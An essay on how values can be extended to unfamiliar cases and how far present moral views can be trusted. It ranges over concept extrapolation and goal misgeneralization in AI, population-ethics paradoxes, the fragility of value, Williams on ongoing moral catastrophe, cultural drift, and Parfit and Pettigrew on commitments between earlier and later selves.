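In his later work, Armstrong accepts that past cases will always be insufficient and asks how to extend a value anyway. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer he co-wrote, discusses what happens to values when the concepts behind them shift as the world changes. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he describes cases ranging in difficulty from a car painted a new colour, which is obviously still a car, to changes so deep that it isn't clear what to do.

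Armstrong's slides on "generalised" models give the example of a Croatian communist and Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s, whose preferences were strong but underdefined. He could be loyal to Croatia, the party and Yugoslavia at once, so he may never have had any reason to rank the three. When Yugoslavia broke up in the early 1990s, he had to choose between them.

In his post *Beyond the human training distribution*, Armstrong gives a stranger example, in which an AI chief executive creates living teddies, grown from human brain tissue, that are not quite illegal. They aren't human, and people already keep less sentient beings as pets. Armstrong says he needs to think more and to know more about whether the teddies can suffer, and that he could decide for or against creating them. More facts would help, but two people who had all of them might still disagree, because neither had values about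 such creatures before.

There has been some technical progress on a much easier problem. In the video game CoinRun, a character avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes programs trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, a program could miss it and run to the end of the level. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, report a program that extends the goal correctly. But the game's designers can tell which extension is correct because they know that the coin was the goal all along, whereas nobody knows which extension is correct for the teddies.

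### When plausible principles conflict

Anna and Ben's experience supports too many rules, but in population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people, our judgements seem to rule out every rule. Beckstead illustrates this with Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox, to which I have added made-up welfare scores.

The small world contains ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each. The divided world contains the same people, just as well off, and another ten billion living separately with a welfare of 60, which is still an excellent life. In the equal world, all twenty billion have a welfare of 85. Many philosophers find each of these claims hard to deny:

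1. The divided world is not worse than the small one, since it only adds people with excellent lives.
2. The equal world is better than the divided one, since it has more welfare in total and no inequality.
3. The small world is better than the equal one, since once there are enough happy people, quality of life matters more than quantity.
4. If one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.

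These claims can't all be true. If the small world is better than the equal one, and the equal one is better than the divided one, then by claim 4 the small world is better than the divided one, which contradicts claim 1.

Someone who cares most about quality might give up claim 1 and rank worlds by average welfare. This puts the small world first, with an average of 100 against 85 and 80. But Parfit also imagined a hell in which everyone suffers greatly, and a second hell with many extra people who suffer slightly less. The second hell has a higher average, so the rule absurdly counts it as better. Although Beckstead warns against rejecting theories because of a few counterexamples, he thinks this one gives people very strong reasons to drop the average rule. People who said that quality mattered more than quantity were thinking about good lives and hadn't noticed that their rule also covered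 terrible ones.

Extrapolating in small steps doesn't avoid the problem, as a puzzle from the philosopher Larry Temkin illustrates. In Beckstead's version, two people each receive electric shocks for nine years. At each step, the number of people doubles and the time falls by a tenth. Every step seems to make things worse, because twice as many people suffer for nearly as long. After 199 steps, about 1.6 × 10^60 people each suffer for less than a quarter of a second. We can judge each small step confidently, but together these judgments imply that the final outcome is worse than nine years of shocks for two people, when to most of us it seems much better.

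The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has found five more impossibility results in population ethics, and Beckstead expects there are many others, since only a few people have looked for them. Beckstead concludes that the most anyone can hope for is "damage control", meaning a theory that preserves most of our values. One population principle could still be true, but it would contradict something that many careful people are sure of.

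### Is value fragile?

If the choice of rule matters this much, a small mistake in describing human values might be disastrous, as Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile*. He warns that a mind that had almost all human values but never got bored would repeat one experience endlessly. Another mind might want the feelings that people enjoy most, but not care whether they correspond to anything real. It would feel as if it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. Yudkowsky claims that there is more than one value whose loss would ruin the future, though he doesn't say this of every value.

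Carlsmith's more exact statement of the general lesson is that extreme optimisation for slightly wrong values tends to lead to a worthless or horrible future. The nearest thing to a formal argument that he has seen compares two ways of scoring possible futures, one that represents what really matters and one that is slightly wrong. The two scores may match fairly well for the futures that people can bring about today, but the match may break down across the much larger range open to a vastly more powerful agent. If it does, you can infer nothing about a future's score on the right scale from its having the highest possible score on the wrong one. You would then expect that future to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter, which is not good at all.

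As Carlsmith says, this argument needs an account of when and why the agreement breaks down. It needn't always break down. If Anna could save as many people as she liked without taking any risks, she would save everyone, and Ben would be delighted, even though they value eight billion lives very differently. He would object only when she began risking everyone's life on gambles that were unlikely to succeed.

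Katja Grace, whose criticism Carlsmith cites, points out that Yudkowsky's examples involve very specific kinds of slight difference. That objection seems fair. Deleting boredom from a list of values changes only a few words, but it produces a mind with no interest in variety at all. A mind that got bored a little more slowly than we do might well create a splendid future. How much a mistake matters also depends on whether anyone can correct it later, which Yudkowsky's mind without boredom never allows.

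*No easy eutopia* describes the related view that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. It uses gambles to compare how good futures are. The best future is more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the best future and early extinction is better than the other for certain. But Anna and Ben disagree about gambles. By Ben's rule, saving 3,000 people achieves 95% of the most value that anyone could ever achieve, whereas Anna would consider it a tiny fraction of the value of saving billions. If they judged whole futures in the same way, Ben would think that many came close to the best, and Anna would think that hardly any did. Our experience doesn't settle which of them is right.

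The argument for fragility may also prove too much, since it applies to human minds as well as inhuman ones. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, or with pleasant experiences that aren't real, and by Yudkowsky's reasoning they would ruin the future. They might change their minds on reflection, but Carlsmith thinks it is far too convenient to assume that everyone would end up agreeing. Anyone who took the argument to its limit would trust only her present self, since even reading a book could change her slightly. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks plenty of people would create a far better future than a paperclip machine would. If so, the future can still be valuable when the values shaping it differ somewhat from ours, and a defender of fragility has to say which differences would ruin it.

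### Choosing a rule anyway

Beckstead's method favours Anna if simplicity counts for much. Anna's rule has nothing to adjust, whereas Ben has to choose a ceiling, and 1,000 looks arbitrary. People trust simple laws in physics because later measurements confirmed their predictions. Ethics has no such record for cases far outside experience, and Beckstead notes that Temkin and Thomas Nagel are deeply sceptical of simplicity as a guide to moral truth. Armstrong and Mindermann's result is another reason for caution, since one of the simplest accounts of anyone's conduct is that the person wants nothing. Simplicity is probably a reasonable tie-breaker, but only between rules that people already find plausible on other grounds.

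Beckstead only partly agrees with Anna. In his thesis proposal, *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, he argued for a limit on how good or bad outcomes can be, but admitted that this had implausible consequences. In the finished dissertation, he recommends using the reckless approach where it seems plausible and the timid one where that does, until someone finds a better answer. He would presumably agree with Anna about the 10,000 lives but not about the one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle the cases in between.

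Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, would question whether Anna and Ben need a rule at all. Particularists hold that a fact that counts in favour of an act in one case may not in another, so a good judge looks closely at each case instead of applying a formula. Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but perhaps not if you learn that he stole it from a library. W. D. Ross took a middle position, listing general duties that can conflict but giving no formula for ranking them. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), a test of how AI systems generalise from people's preferences, uses six of these duties, including fidelity and reparation, partly because they are less absolute than a single principle.

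Particularism describes well how people handle familiar complications, but it is less helpful in the large disaster. People learn to judge cases sensitively by dealing with similar ones, and nobody in the fund has dealt with anything similar. A particularist must still choose between the gamble and the certain 1,000. If she refuses, nobody gets rescued, which Anna, Ben and presumably she herself would consider the worst result. If she picks the certain 1,000 because it feels right, she is extrapolating too, since she is trusting her feelings about numbers far larger than any she has experience of, and she has no formula that anyone else can check.

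One reader of Alexander's post suggested staying where several moral systems agree, so that people wouldn't destroy the universe to prevent suffering even if their own theory required it. Another reader thought this was good advice for anyone without the power to do such things, which is everyone now alive, but doubtful advice for a being with that power. The advice also works only if the systems agree on some option. Anna and Ben agree that either rescue is better than none, but that doesn't settle which one to attempt.

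They could hedge by averaging the values the two rules give, weighted by how likely each rule is to be right. If you think the rules equally likely, the gamble scores 2,750 and the certainty 816. With this method, anyone who gives Anna's rule more than about a 3% chance of being right will take the gamble, because the stakes are so much larger under her rule than under Ben's. If you instead count only which option each rule favours, weighted by your confidence in the rule, 51% confidence in Ben's is enough to choose the certainty. So you need a further rule to decide how to hedge, and you can't learn it from a career spent rescuing fifty people at a time.

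*Accounting for Context* (2026) proposes changing the weights to suit the situation, with less confidence in rule-based theories when a case is new. One of its examples is a rescue robot that must never let a human come to harm. A robot that took this rule literally might stop someone from performing an emergency tracheostomy, cutting open a victim's windpipe so he can breathe. The proposal works well there because everybody knows the rule's purpose and can see that following it literally would defeat that purpose. In the large disaster, people disagree about which choice would be the mistake, so they can't tell which rule deserves less weight.

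Waiting for new cases is often the best response when possible. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, programs that trained more often with the coin in random places were less likely to ignore it. Anna and Ben might similarly learn from larger disasters which of their rules they could live with. But the new cases have to differ in the right way, and they would learn nothing about rescuing 10,000 people from a hundred more rescues of fifty. Even when judging larger disasters, they may barely register a tenfold difference in the size of a harm. And sometimes they can't wait, because if the 1,000 people are on a sinking ship, they will drown before anyone settles the theory.

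## Does the history of moral change show that we are probably wrong?

Anna and Ben have no experience of large disasters to learn from, but there is a long and mostly bad record of societies trusting their own moral judgement. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, Evan Williams (2015) infers from this record that our own society is probably doing something terrible without knowing it.

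Williams defines a moral catastrophe as large-scale wrongdoing, closer to killing or enslaving people than to insulting them, for which many members of the society share responsibility. He doubts that any society before ours avoided oppressing people for their race, sex, religion or parentage, exploiting foreigners, and routinely torturing prisoners. He isn't a historian and says this is largely his own impression, but he suspects that many of the people involved were sincere, such as the crusaders and inquisitors who thought they were serving a just God.

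The Romans congratulated themselves on being civilised because, unlike the barbarians, they had abolished human sacrifice. Williams agrees that this was progress, but the Romans still kept slaves and crucified people. He thinks that we, like the Romans, can see how far our values have come but not how far they have left to go. His parents grew up when most people took racial segregation for granted, so if today's values are correct, his generation is the first to find them obvious. He calls it "un-Copernican" to assume that one's own generation happens to be the first. The first people to get everything right will probably have had parents who got nearly everything right, and our parents didn't.

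Williams can rely on present values to judge that the Romans were wrong without defeating his own argument. He needs to show only that those values probably include at least one grave mistake, not that they are unreliable in general. An accountant who finds an error in each of the last forty years' accounts should expect one in this year's too, even if she trusts her arithmetic.

An easier objection is that the forty societies copied each other, so one mistake about slavery turns up many times in the record and shouldn't be counted as separate evidence each time. We may also be better than the Romans at finding our mistakes, because we can read what their victims and ours have written. Williams would reply that values are changing faster now than they did in Rome, so they are less likely to have finished changing.

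### Fifteen small doubts

Williams also makes an argument that does not depend on history. Suppose you are 95% sure of each of fifteen independent claims, such as that legal abortion is not a moral catastrophe, that America's high rate of imprisonment is not one, and that world poverty is not one. The chance that all fifteen are true is 0.95^15, or about 46%. To be 90% sure of all fifteen, you would have to be about 99.3% sure of each one.

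Either answer to a moral question could often be a mistake. If fetuses have the same right to life as adults, Williams says, the United States has tolerated about a million murders a year for decades. If consciousness is what matters, and a pig has a hundredth as much of it as a person, then slaughtering a hundred million pigs a year is about as bad as killing a million people. If neither fetuses nor pigs count, then a million or so women a year are having babies after accidental pregnancies, often with great harm to their education and careers, perhaps because their culture taught them that they had a duty that doesn't exist.

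The 46% figure depends on the doubts being independent. Williams points out that some of them exclude each other, since a country can't punish the same crime both too harshly and too leniently. If all fifteen 5% risks excluded each other, they would add up to 75%, and you could be only 25% sure that you had made no mistake. But if they all came from a single source, so that you were wrong about everything or nothing, you could be 95% sure. Williams thinks a full list would be much longer than fifteen and that some items deserve more than 5%, which makes it hard to justify confidence near 95%.

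We can't tell from either argument which value to give up. If you hold a hundred independent moral beliefs and are 95% sure of each, the chance that you are right about all of them is about 0.6%, but you are still probably right about nearly all. It would be foolish to abandon any particular one just because you are almost certainly wrong about something.

### Why any path seems to lead to its end

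Williams has to judge the Romans by his own values, which are the most recent part of the moral history he is checking. He has no unchanging standard like the arithmetic the accountant uses to check old accounts.

In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) considers the objection that anyone who accepts the moral views of their own time will naturally think them closer to correct than the views they replaced. He says this is close to true by definition. Someone who had grown up with the values of the Virginia plantations and accepted them would think that *we* had gone astray.

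An invented example shows how strong the appearance of progress can be. Suppose that a society has a hundred yes-or-no values, such as whether people may lend at interest or marry their cousins. In every century, each value has a 10% chance of flipping for no reason at all. The share of today's values that the society held n centuries ago will be, on average,

(1 + 0.8^n) / 2.

People one century ago agreed with people today on 90% of the questions. Agreement falls to about 66% five centuries back and about 55% ten centuries back. It never falls below half, because a value that flips twice is back where it started. A historian in this society would see a thousand years of steady improvement leading up to her own values, although nothing had improved. A historian five centuries ago would have seen the same pattern leading up to his. People a thousand years from now will agree with people today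 on about 55% of the questions, and will see today's values as an early stage on the way to their own.

The writer Holden Karnofsky has proposed a "future-proof ethics", which means trying to make choices that will still look good after a great deal of moral progress. In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, he says a common response was that we needn't care what later generations think, because their views will have changed at random, as ours did. He replies that by progress he means only changes that you, the reader, would consider improvements, perhaps because they result from better knowledge and reasoning. He doesn't think morality is objective, but he cares what a future version of himself who had learned and reflected more would think of his choices. He compares this to taste in art, which he considers subjective, though he still thinks some art is better than other art.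 He thinks he has a deep disagreement with anyone who dismisses the growing acceptance of homosexuality as one more random change.

His reply doesn't show that any particular change was an improvement, or how to recognise one in advance.

Even if values have changed at random, that should reassure only anti-realists, who can say that neither the Romans nor our descendants need be mistaken in disagreeing with us. Williams is writing for moral realists. If there are moral facts and values have been flipping at random, then our present values are right only by luck, on about half of all yes-or-no questions, which would make it more likely that we are doing something terrible. Given the objection, Williams can't say that the Romans began making moral progress and later people continued it, but his conclusion doesn't depend on that claim.

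### Telling progress from drift

Schwitzgebel suggests a way to test whether changes in a society's values are more than a random walk. He imagines rating each society on twenty-six values from −1 to +1. If the correct rating for racial equality is +0.8, societies near +0.8 should tend to stay there, and a society at −0.6 should move towards it over the centuries, with some setbacks. If values change at random, societies should be no more likely to stay at one rating than at another, and a trend in one society should be as likely to run the opposite way in another as the same way. A single society can drift in one direction for centuries by chance, so a serious test would need many societies over a very long time.

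The invented society shows what result to look for in such a test. Suppose each wrong value has a 10% chance per century of being corrected, and each right value has a 2% chance of going wrong. In the long run, about five-sixths of the society's values will be right. Two such societies that never meet will eventually agree on 72% of questions, compared with 50% if both change at random.

But the same calculation works if you swap the words "right" and "wrong". Anything that pushes every society in the same direction will make them agree, and growing rich or moving to cities might do this just as moral insight might. Galor, Klemp and Wainstock's economic theory of culture in *Cultural Evolution* (2026) includes convergence that results from adapting to a common environment and common norms. So if unconnected societies come to agree, we still need to find out why.

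Values around the world may not be converging. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed surveys of 406,185 people in 76 countries from 1981 to 2022. National values moved further apart overall, especially on tolerance and self-expression, where rich Western countries moved away from the rest of the world. But the values of neighbouring countries became more alike.

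Forty years is a short time in moral history, and a survey records only what people are willing to tell an interviewer. Countries can also move in the same direction while the gap between them grows. To take made-up figures, if acceptance of homosexuality rises from 30% to 80% in one country and from 10% to 25% in another, the gap grows from 20 points to 55. Still, the study makes it harder to claim that the whole world is visibly settling on liberal values. It doesn't show whether the world should, since the majority could be wrong, and neighbours who agree may only have copied each other.

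How a change came about is also evidence. It counts in favour of a change if people made it because they had learned something, if those who have lived under both arrangements prefer the new one, and if people still endorse it once they know what caused it. It also counts if the change was an improvement by standards that some people held before it. The problem with the hundred values is that everyone judges the path from its end, but people who wanted a change before it happened did not judge it that way.

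These tests also rely on present values, but most people already use similar ones to judge whether a friend has grown wiser or merely changed.

### Abolition

Allen Buchanan and Rachell Powell's *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) treats recent moral history as a series of extensions of moral concern to more beings. Sauer's *Moral Teleology* (2023) lists the four developments they stress: people have given animals more moral standing, come to see morality as applying everywhere, built a culture of human rights, and stopped making a person's standing depend on how useful they are as a partner. The last protects small children and severely disabled people, who may have little to offer in return.

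Sauer thinks this account leaves out too much. He classes abolition as a gain in equality, and suspects that wider concern is often a by-product of other changes. For instance, as societies grow, they let more people share the benefits of cooperation on fairer terms, which reduces prejudice against outsiders.

Better information did more to remove one excuse for slavery than to show that slavery was wrong. Defenders of American slavery relied on false beliefs about race, and Sauer gives the debunking of such beliefs as one way that prejudice dies out. He quotes the philosopher William FitzPatrick, who says that people discover the evil of racist voting laws partly by learning that race has nothing to do with voting responsibly. But Roman slavery didn't depend on race. A Roman who bought a Greek to teach his sons knew that the man was clever, and may have paid more for him because of it.

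The agreement between countries is also less impressive because they didn't all reach it independently. Britain used its navy and many treaties to press other countries to give up the slave trade. Legal slavery has stayed abolished almost everywhere, as Schwitzgebel would expect if opposition to slavery is a value that is hard to abandon. But Nazi Germany subjected millions of people to forced labour, which shows that a country could still abandon it.

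Freed slaves had experienced both slavery and freedom, and very few wanted to be slaves again. Yet in Rome, many freedmen bought slaves of their own. Their choices are excellent evidence that being a slave is dreadful, but they are evidence that slavery is wrong only if you add, as Kitcher would, that the slave's experience matters as much as the owner's.

Abolition is the moral change least undermined by an explanation of its causes. Suppose it succeeded largely because machines and wage labour had made slaves less profitable. That would help explain why governments listened in the nineteenth century and not in the sixteenth, but slavery did the same things to slaves in both centuries, so an abolitionist could accept the explanation and keep all her reasons. It would be harder for a planter to keep believing that his slaves were content after learning that he believed it because he profited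 from it.

The philosopher Michael Huemer goes further and sees such changes as evidence for moral realism. As Sauer describes his argument, slavery, torture and war have declined and democracy has spread over the last three centuries, too quickly for genetic evolution to explain. Huemer thinks some people are less biased than their neighbours and tend to gain influence, and that as a society's biases weaken, its members will see the moral truth more clearly. Sauer replies that people who reason carefully from bad starting points may still reach bad conclusions.

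He also denies there is any convergence to explain, because he thinks people everywhere have always agreed on the most basic values. If he is right, abolitionists were applying old values more consistently. He is probably partly right, but values that basic are as vague as love of one's neighbour was in the case of usury. A Roman who accepted slavery could also have said that cruelty is bad.

The clearest difference between abolition and a random change in values is that slaves objected to slavery at the time. The Romans could have heard the case against it from the slaves in their own households. Our condemnation of the Romans therefore doesn't depend entirely on judging them by the values we ended up with, and Williams has at least one example of a society that was gravely wrong without knowing it.

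### The standing of animals

Buchanan and Powell count greater concern for animals as progress, but many people still dispute it, and the same evidence is less decisive here.

We can learn a good deal from research about what a pig feels, and it might one day let us replace Williams's guess of a hundredth with a better figure. But research can't settle whether the wrongness of killing something is proportional to how conscious it is, because two people can agree about everything that happens in a pig's brain and still disagree about whether it is wrong to kill pigs for food.

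Jains and Buddhists in India and followers of Pythagoras in Greece all objected to killing animals, and if these objections arose separately, that is some evidence that they are right. But most societies eat more meat as they get richer, so what people say about killing animals and what they do seem to be moving in opposite directions. Asking people who have given up meat, including those who later went back to it, doesn't help either, because they know what both diets are like for a person but not what it is like to be an animal killed for food.

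Sauer quotes the philosopher Bruce Waller, who says that his belief that it is wrong to make animals suffer needlessly came from seeing *Bambi* at an impressionable age. Had he seen *Rambo* instead, Waller says, he would be a contented carnivore. He says he can recognise this without wavering, which is reasonable because a pig's pain doesn't depend on which films he saw as a child. But someone who cares about deer and not about rats will probably find it hard to defend the difference once she knows that her sympathy depends on the size of an animal's eyes.

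Moral concern has also narrowed in places. People in some societies believed they owed food and drink to their dead ancestors, and few people in rich countries believe this now. Whether this change was progress depends mostly on whether the dead can be hungry, so it is a better example of moral change through knowledge than abolition or vegetarianism. It also shows that the number of beings a society includes in its moral concern is a poor measure of how well it is doing morally.

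Greater concern for animals therefore looks like more than a random change, although the case for it is weaker than the case for abolition. The pigs do object in their own way, and if they turn out to matter as much as Williams fears, our descendants will be able to say that we could hear those objections at the time.

### Has cultural evolution stopped working?

Sauer thinks the direction of social change is not an accident. On his account, societies pass their norms and institutions on to each generation, and the process that determines which of them survive tends to favour improvements. Over time, he thinks, societies accumulate moral gains and store them in institutions, which preserve them more reliably than people's memories do. He allows for long periods of decline, and he doesn't believe in a final goal or in moral facts.

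Sauer puts more weight on well-being than Buchanan and Powell do, and complains that they don't even list it as a kind of moral progress. When income per head is four times as high, people rate their lives about one point higher on a scale from 1 to 10, and fewer of their children die. This matters for the problem of judging the past by the values we ended up with, because Roman parents wanted their children to live too. But Sauer counts both better social conditions and better values as moral progress, and a Roman who would have envied our hospitals might still have been disgusted by our marriage customs.

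Robin Hanson was fairly relaxed about changing values in 2010, but he is now much more worried about where they are going. Like Sauer, he thinks in terms of cultural evolution, but he believes it has broken down. Evolution needs variety, selection and a fairly stable environment. In *Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift*, he says that a few centuries ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, many of which faced frequent war, plague and famine, and its economy took about a thousand years to double. It now has a handful of large cultures, so rich and peaceful that they almost never die, and its economy doubles every twenty years. Bad norms no longer destroy the cultures that adopt them, or at least not soon enough for anyone to notice.

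In *Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift*, a recent version of the argument, Hanson says that people should change things only as fast as they can find out how the changes turned out. A business usually finds out quickly that an idea was bad, but a culture that changes its norms about marriage or war may not find out for a century. He thinks that artists, philosophers and political activists saw the prestige inventors had gained and began to innovate in morals, with no way to tell which innovations worked. His examples of the new norms include opposition to slavery and corporal punishment and support for democracy. His clearest sign of trouble is falling fertility. By his figures, births peaked in 2016 and the world's population will begin to shrink in about thirty years.

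A reader replied with a list of changes that people had tried and then reversed. European families stopped sending their babies to wet nurses, and factories stopped employing children once everybody could see what the work did to them. Even if some of this history is rough, it shows that feedback comes faster for some norms than for others. Freed slaves could report the results of abolition the same day, but nobody can tell that soon whether a society without slaves will still exist in five hundred years.

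Hanson seems to be asking this question in *Your Conscience Is Not A Moral Oracle*, where he says that his usual standard for moral truth is Darwinian adaptiveness, for cultures as well as genes. He argues that conscience is not direct evidence about morality, since it comes mostly from our genes, parents and teachers, and is mainly evidence that a view has lasted. His argument resembles the evolutionary debunking of moral beliefs, except that he replaces the standard he debunks with his own. By that standard, if a slave-owning society outgrew and replaced all the free ones, its norms would have been better, which few people will accept.

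Hanson's "drift" can include changes in values that people made through learning or for excellent reasons, if no selection pressure favoured those changes. Abolition may be an example.

Hanson's argument is much stronger as a warning about survival. He says that features of our culture such as gender equality and open inquiry will last only if the cultures that have them last. The Amish and the Haredim, an ultra-Orthodox Jewish group, are doubling in number about every twenty years. A group that kept this up would be about a thousand times larger after two centuries. If the descendants of such groups inherit the world, they will presumably see history as having led to them, with some mistakes along the way. But their success would only show which values had led people to have more descendants.

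Hanson has recently qualified his view. In *Cultural Scope*, he notes that the largest cultures now determine fewer features of people's lives than they used to and leave more to firms and other small groups that can experiment, so the large cultures' drift is probably less severe. His dates are also open to question. In *We Must Change How We Source Morality*, he places the jump from inheriting morals to working them out for oneself at around 1900, but a reader objected that Socrates, Epicurus and Abelard had been doing this long before. Brazil, the last country in the Americas to abolish slavery, did so in 1888, so the youth movements of the twentieth century could not have ended slavery there.

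### What people expect of later values

People who accept that past societies were wrong still find it hard to believe that their own values will change much. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They asked some how much their personality, values and tastes had changed in the past ten years, and others how much they expected to change in the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than those ten years older reported. In a smaller experiment on tastes, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band perform in ten years' time, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform today.

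The main comparison is between different people, and the 40-year-olds may have exaggerated how much they had changed. For personality, the researchers could compare the answers with a survey that tested the same people about ten years apart, which suggested that the error was mostly in the predictions. They had no such check for values. Change over one person's life also differs from change over centuries, since people may grow more cautious with age even in a society whose values stay the same.

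The result does weaken one common argument, since a person's inability to imagine giving up a value is poor evidence that she will keep it. But it doesn't follow that she ought to give it up, or that her later self will know better. A woman who cares less about injustice at sixty than she did at twenty may have gained perspective, or she may just have less energy for it.

People also tend to think that others will come to share their opinions. Rogers, Moore and Norton (2017) report six studies of this in *The Belief in a Favorable Future*, covering political views, scientific beliefs, and tastes in products and entertainment. People on opposite sides of a question expected future opinion to move towards their own view. This tendency was stronger than the tendency to overestimate how many people already agree with you. It appeared in several cultures and was strongest when people regarded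 their view as objective rather than a matter of taste. An experiment on political donations involving 660,542 people suggested that it can affect what people do now.

These studies measured what people expected, not whether their expectations came true. But opinion can't move toward both the supporters and the opponents of the same politician, so at least some of them were mistaken about where it was heading, though not necessarily about the politician. Someone who learns of this research can no longer cite her expectation that future people will agree with her as evidence that she is right, because her opponents expect the same. This applies to anyone who defends a present cause by saying that it is on the right side of history, and to a reader of Williams who is sure that the great wrong we are failing to notice will turn out to be the one she already campaigns against.

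Expecting the future to agree with you may also make you lazy. In a lecture published as *The Perils of Believing in Progress* (2026), the political theorist Jacob Levy argues that people should give up the belief that history bends towards justice. Few people will work for progress if it seems either impossible or inevitable. The abolitionists spent decades collecting signatures, and would have had little reason to do so if they had thought the next generation was bound to free the slaves anyway.

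## Do earlier people's values have any claim on later choosers?

Someone who can't count on later people to agree with her may want to commit them in advance. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagines a man who does this to himself. A young nineteenth-century Russian socialist will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that ideals fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age, having become a cynic, he asks her to revoke the document.

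Normally the person who receives a promise can release the person who made it. An exception is when you make a friend promise never to give you cigarettes, however much you beg. She can ignore your begging because addiction clouds your judgement. But the older Russian has simply changed his mind, with nothing clouding his judgement. Parfit suggests that his wife may still feel bound, because she made her promise to the young man, who is no longer there to release her, just as a friend who has died could not release her from a promise to help his children.

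This way of thinking fits Parfit's view that a person survives in roughly the way a nation does, through connections that can be strong or weak. For a person, these are mainly memories, intentions and character traits. Just as historians can treat medieval and post-imperial England as one country or as successive ones, the wife can think of her husband as a series of selves. Parfit says only that his view makes her attitude more plausible, not that it proves her right.

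Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that if the older man is a different self, the young man had no right to sign away the older man's inheritance. Parfit finds it plausible that a promise can bind only the present self of the person who makes it. Beck adds that the wife is twenty years older too, so she may no longer be the self who promised. He also argues that she may not even be the Russian's wife, since the man she married has, in the relevant sense, died.

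The objection about the land is serious, though the point about the widow is partly a joke. The more the older man resembles a different person, the better the wife's reason for thinking that he can't release her from her promise, and the weaker the young man's excuse for giving away land that would have been the older man's. She might owe it to the young man to keep her promise and still think that the older man has a fair complaint about the document.

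### Averaging over a life

Pettigrew (2018), in a draft of *Choosing for Changing Selves*, which came out as a book the following year, treats a person as a group whose members are her past, present and future selves. They share a life but may not share values. He proposes that she choose by a weighted average of what all of them want:

V = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + w₃V₃

Here each V is the value that one self puts on an option, and the weights add up to 1.

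One of Pettigrew's characters, Aneri, must choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. Police work allows very little self-direction, so she would find it frustrating with her present values. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs. As a police officer she would probably come to value conformity more, and the job would then suit her very slightly better than conservation work would suit her present values. The ratings below and the younger Aneri who prized her independence are invented.

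| | Past Aneri | Present Aneri | Future Aneri, after taking the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Conservation | 9 | 7 | 7 |

If she gives 10% of the weight to her past self, 40% to her present self and 50% to her future self, the police score 0.1 + 1.2 + 4.0 = 5.3 and conservation scores 0.9 + 2.8 + 3.5 = 7.2. If she gives 90% to her future self and 5% to each of the others, the police score higher, with 7.4 to conservation's 7.1.

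Pettigrew averages values but not beliefs. If Aneri once had some evidence about police pay, her current beliefs already reflect it, so she doesn't need to consult her younger self about it. On his view, she still needs to consider her younger self's love of independence, because no amount of information would turn one self's values into another's. He compares her to someone deciding for a group. The members can't complain if she relies on her own well-informed beliefs, since they all want the truth, but they can complain if she considers only her own values.

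The weights given to different selves are the weak point of Pettigrew's theory. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, observes that the theory requires only that the weights add up to one. She discusses Pettigrew's example of Fernando, who can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to charity but knows that once he retires he will want to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks Fernando may reasonably favour his present self, because people who give more weight to the selves they most resemble are less likely to drop their values whenever other values would be easier to satisfy.

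Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to the portraits. Burri thinks it at least reasonable to say that the older Fernanda's values deserve more weight because they are better. Similarly, suppose the Russian had been a hard-hearted young landlord who bound himself never to give away any land, and then grew kinder. Few readers would want his wife to hold him to it. So those who side with the young socialist may do so because they like his ideals rather than because they think an earlier self has authority over a later one.

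### Choosing what will change you

Pettigrew faced a choice like Aneri's when he spent years wondering whether to adopt a child. He expected that as a parent he might come to value time with the child more than time with his friends. According to Burri, the philosopher L. A. Paul objects that people can never adequately predict how a wholly new kind of experience would change their outlook. If Paul is right, Aneri may not be able to fill in the third column of her table.

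Being glad of a choice afterwards doesn't show that it was the right one. In Pettigrew's example, Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. She knows that if she conceives now, she will love that particular child and wouldn't exchange it for the healthy one she might have had. She would be glad of her choice, yet she clearly ought to wait. Paul and Cass Sunstein have raised a similar worry about "nudges", which steer people's choices without forcing them. As Pettigrew explains it, someone may approve of having been nudged only because the nudge changed her values.

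Regret is no more reliable. Another of Pettigrew's characters is thinking of writing a novel that would meet her present standards. She would regret either choice, because writing the novel would raise her standards above it, while not writing it would leave her standards as they are.

A generation can expect its children to approve of much of what it taught them, and their approval will be about as good a justification as Deborah's.

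### Jefferson's nineteen years

Parfit remarks that most of us don't think our commitments bind our children. In September 1789, Thomas Jefferson tried to turn this idea into a rule for governments. *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* starts from the principle that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use something and take what it produces without owning it. Jefferson argued that if a man could leave debts on his land after his death, he could spend several generations' income from it in advance, and the land would belong to the dead.

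Jefferson believed that nobody had yet asked whether one generation may bind another, but much of his letter was less original than he thought. The idea that the earth belongs to the living was already a cliché, according to *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living* (Sloan, 1993).

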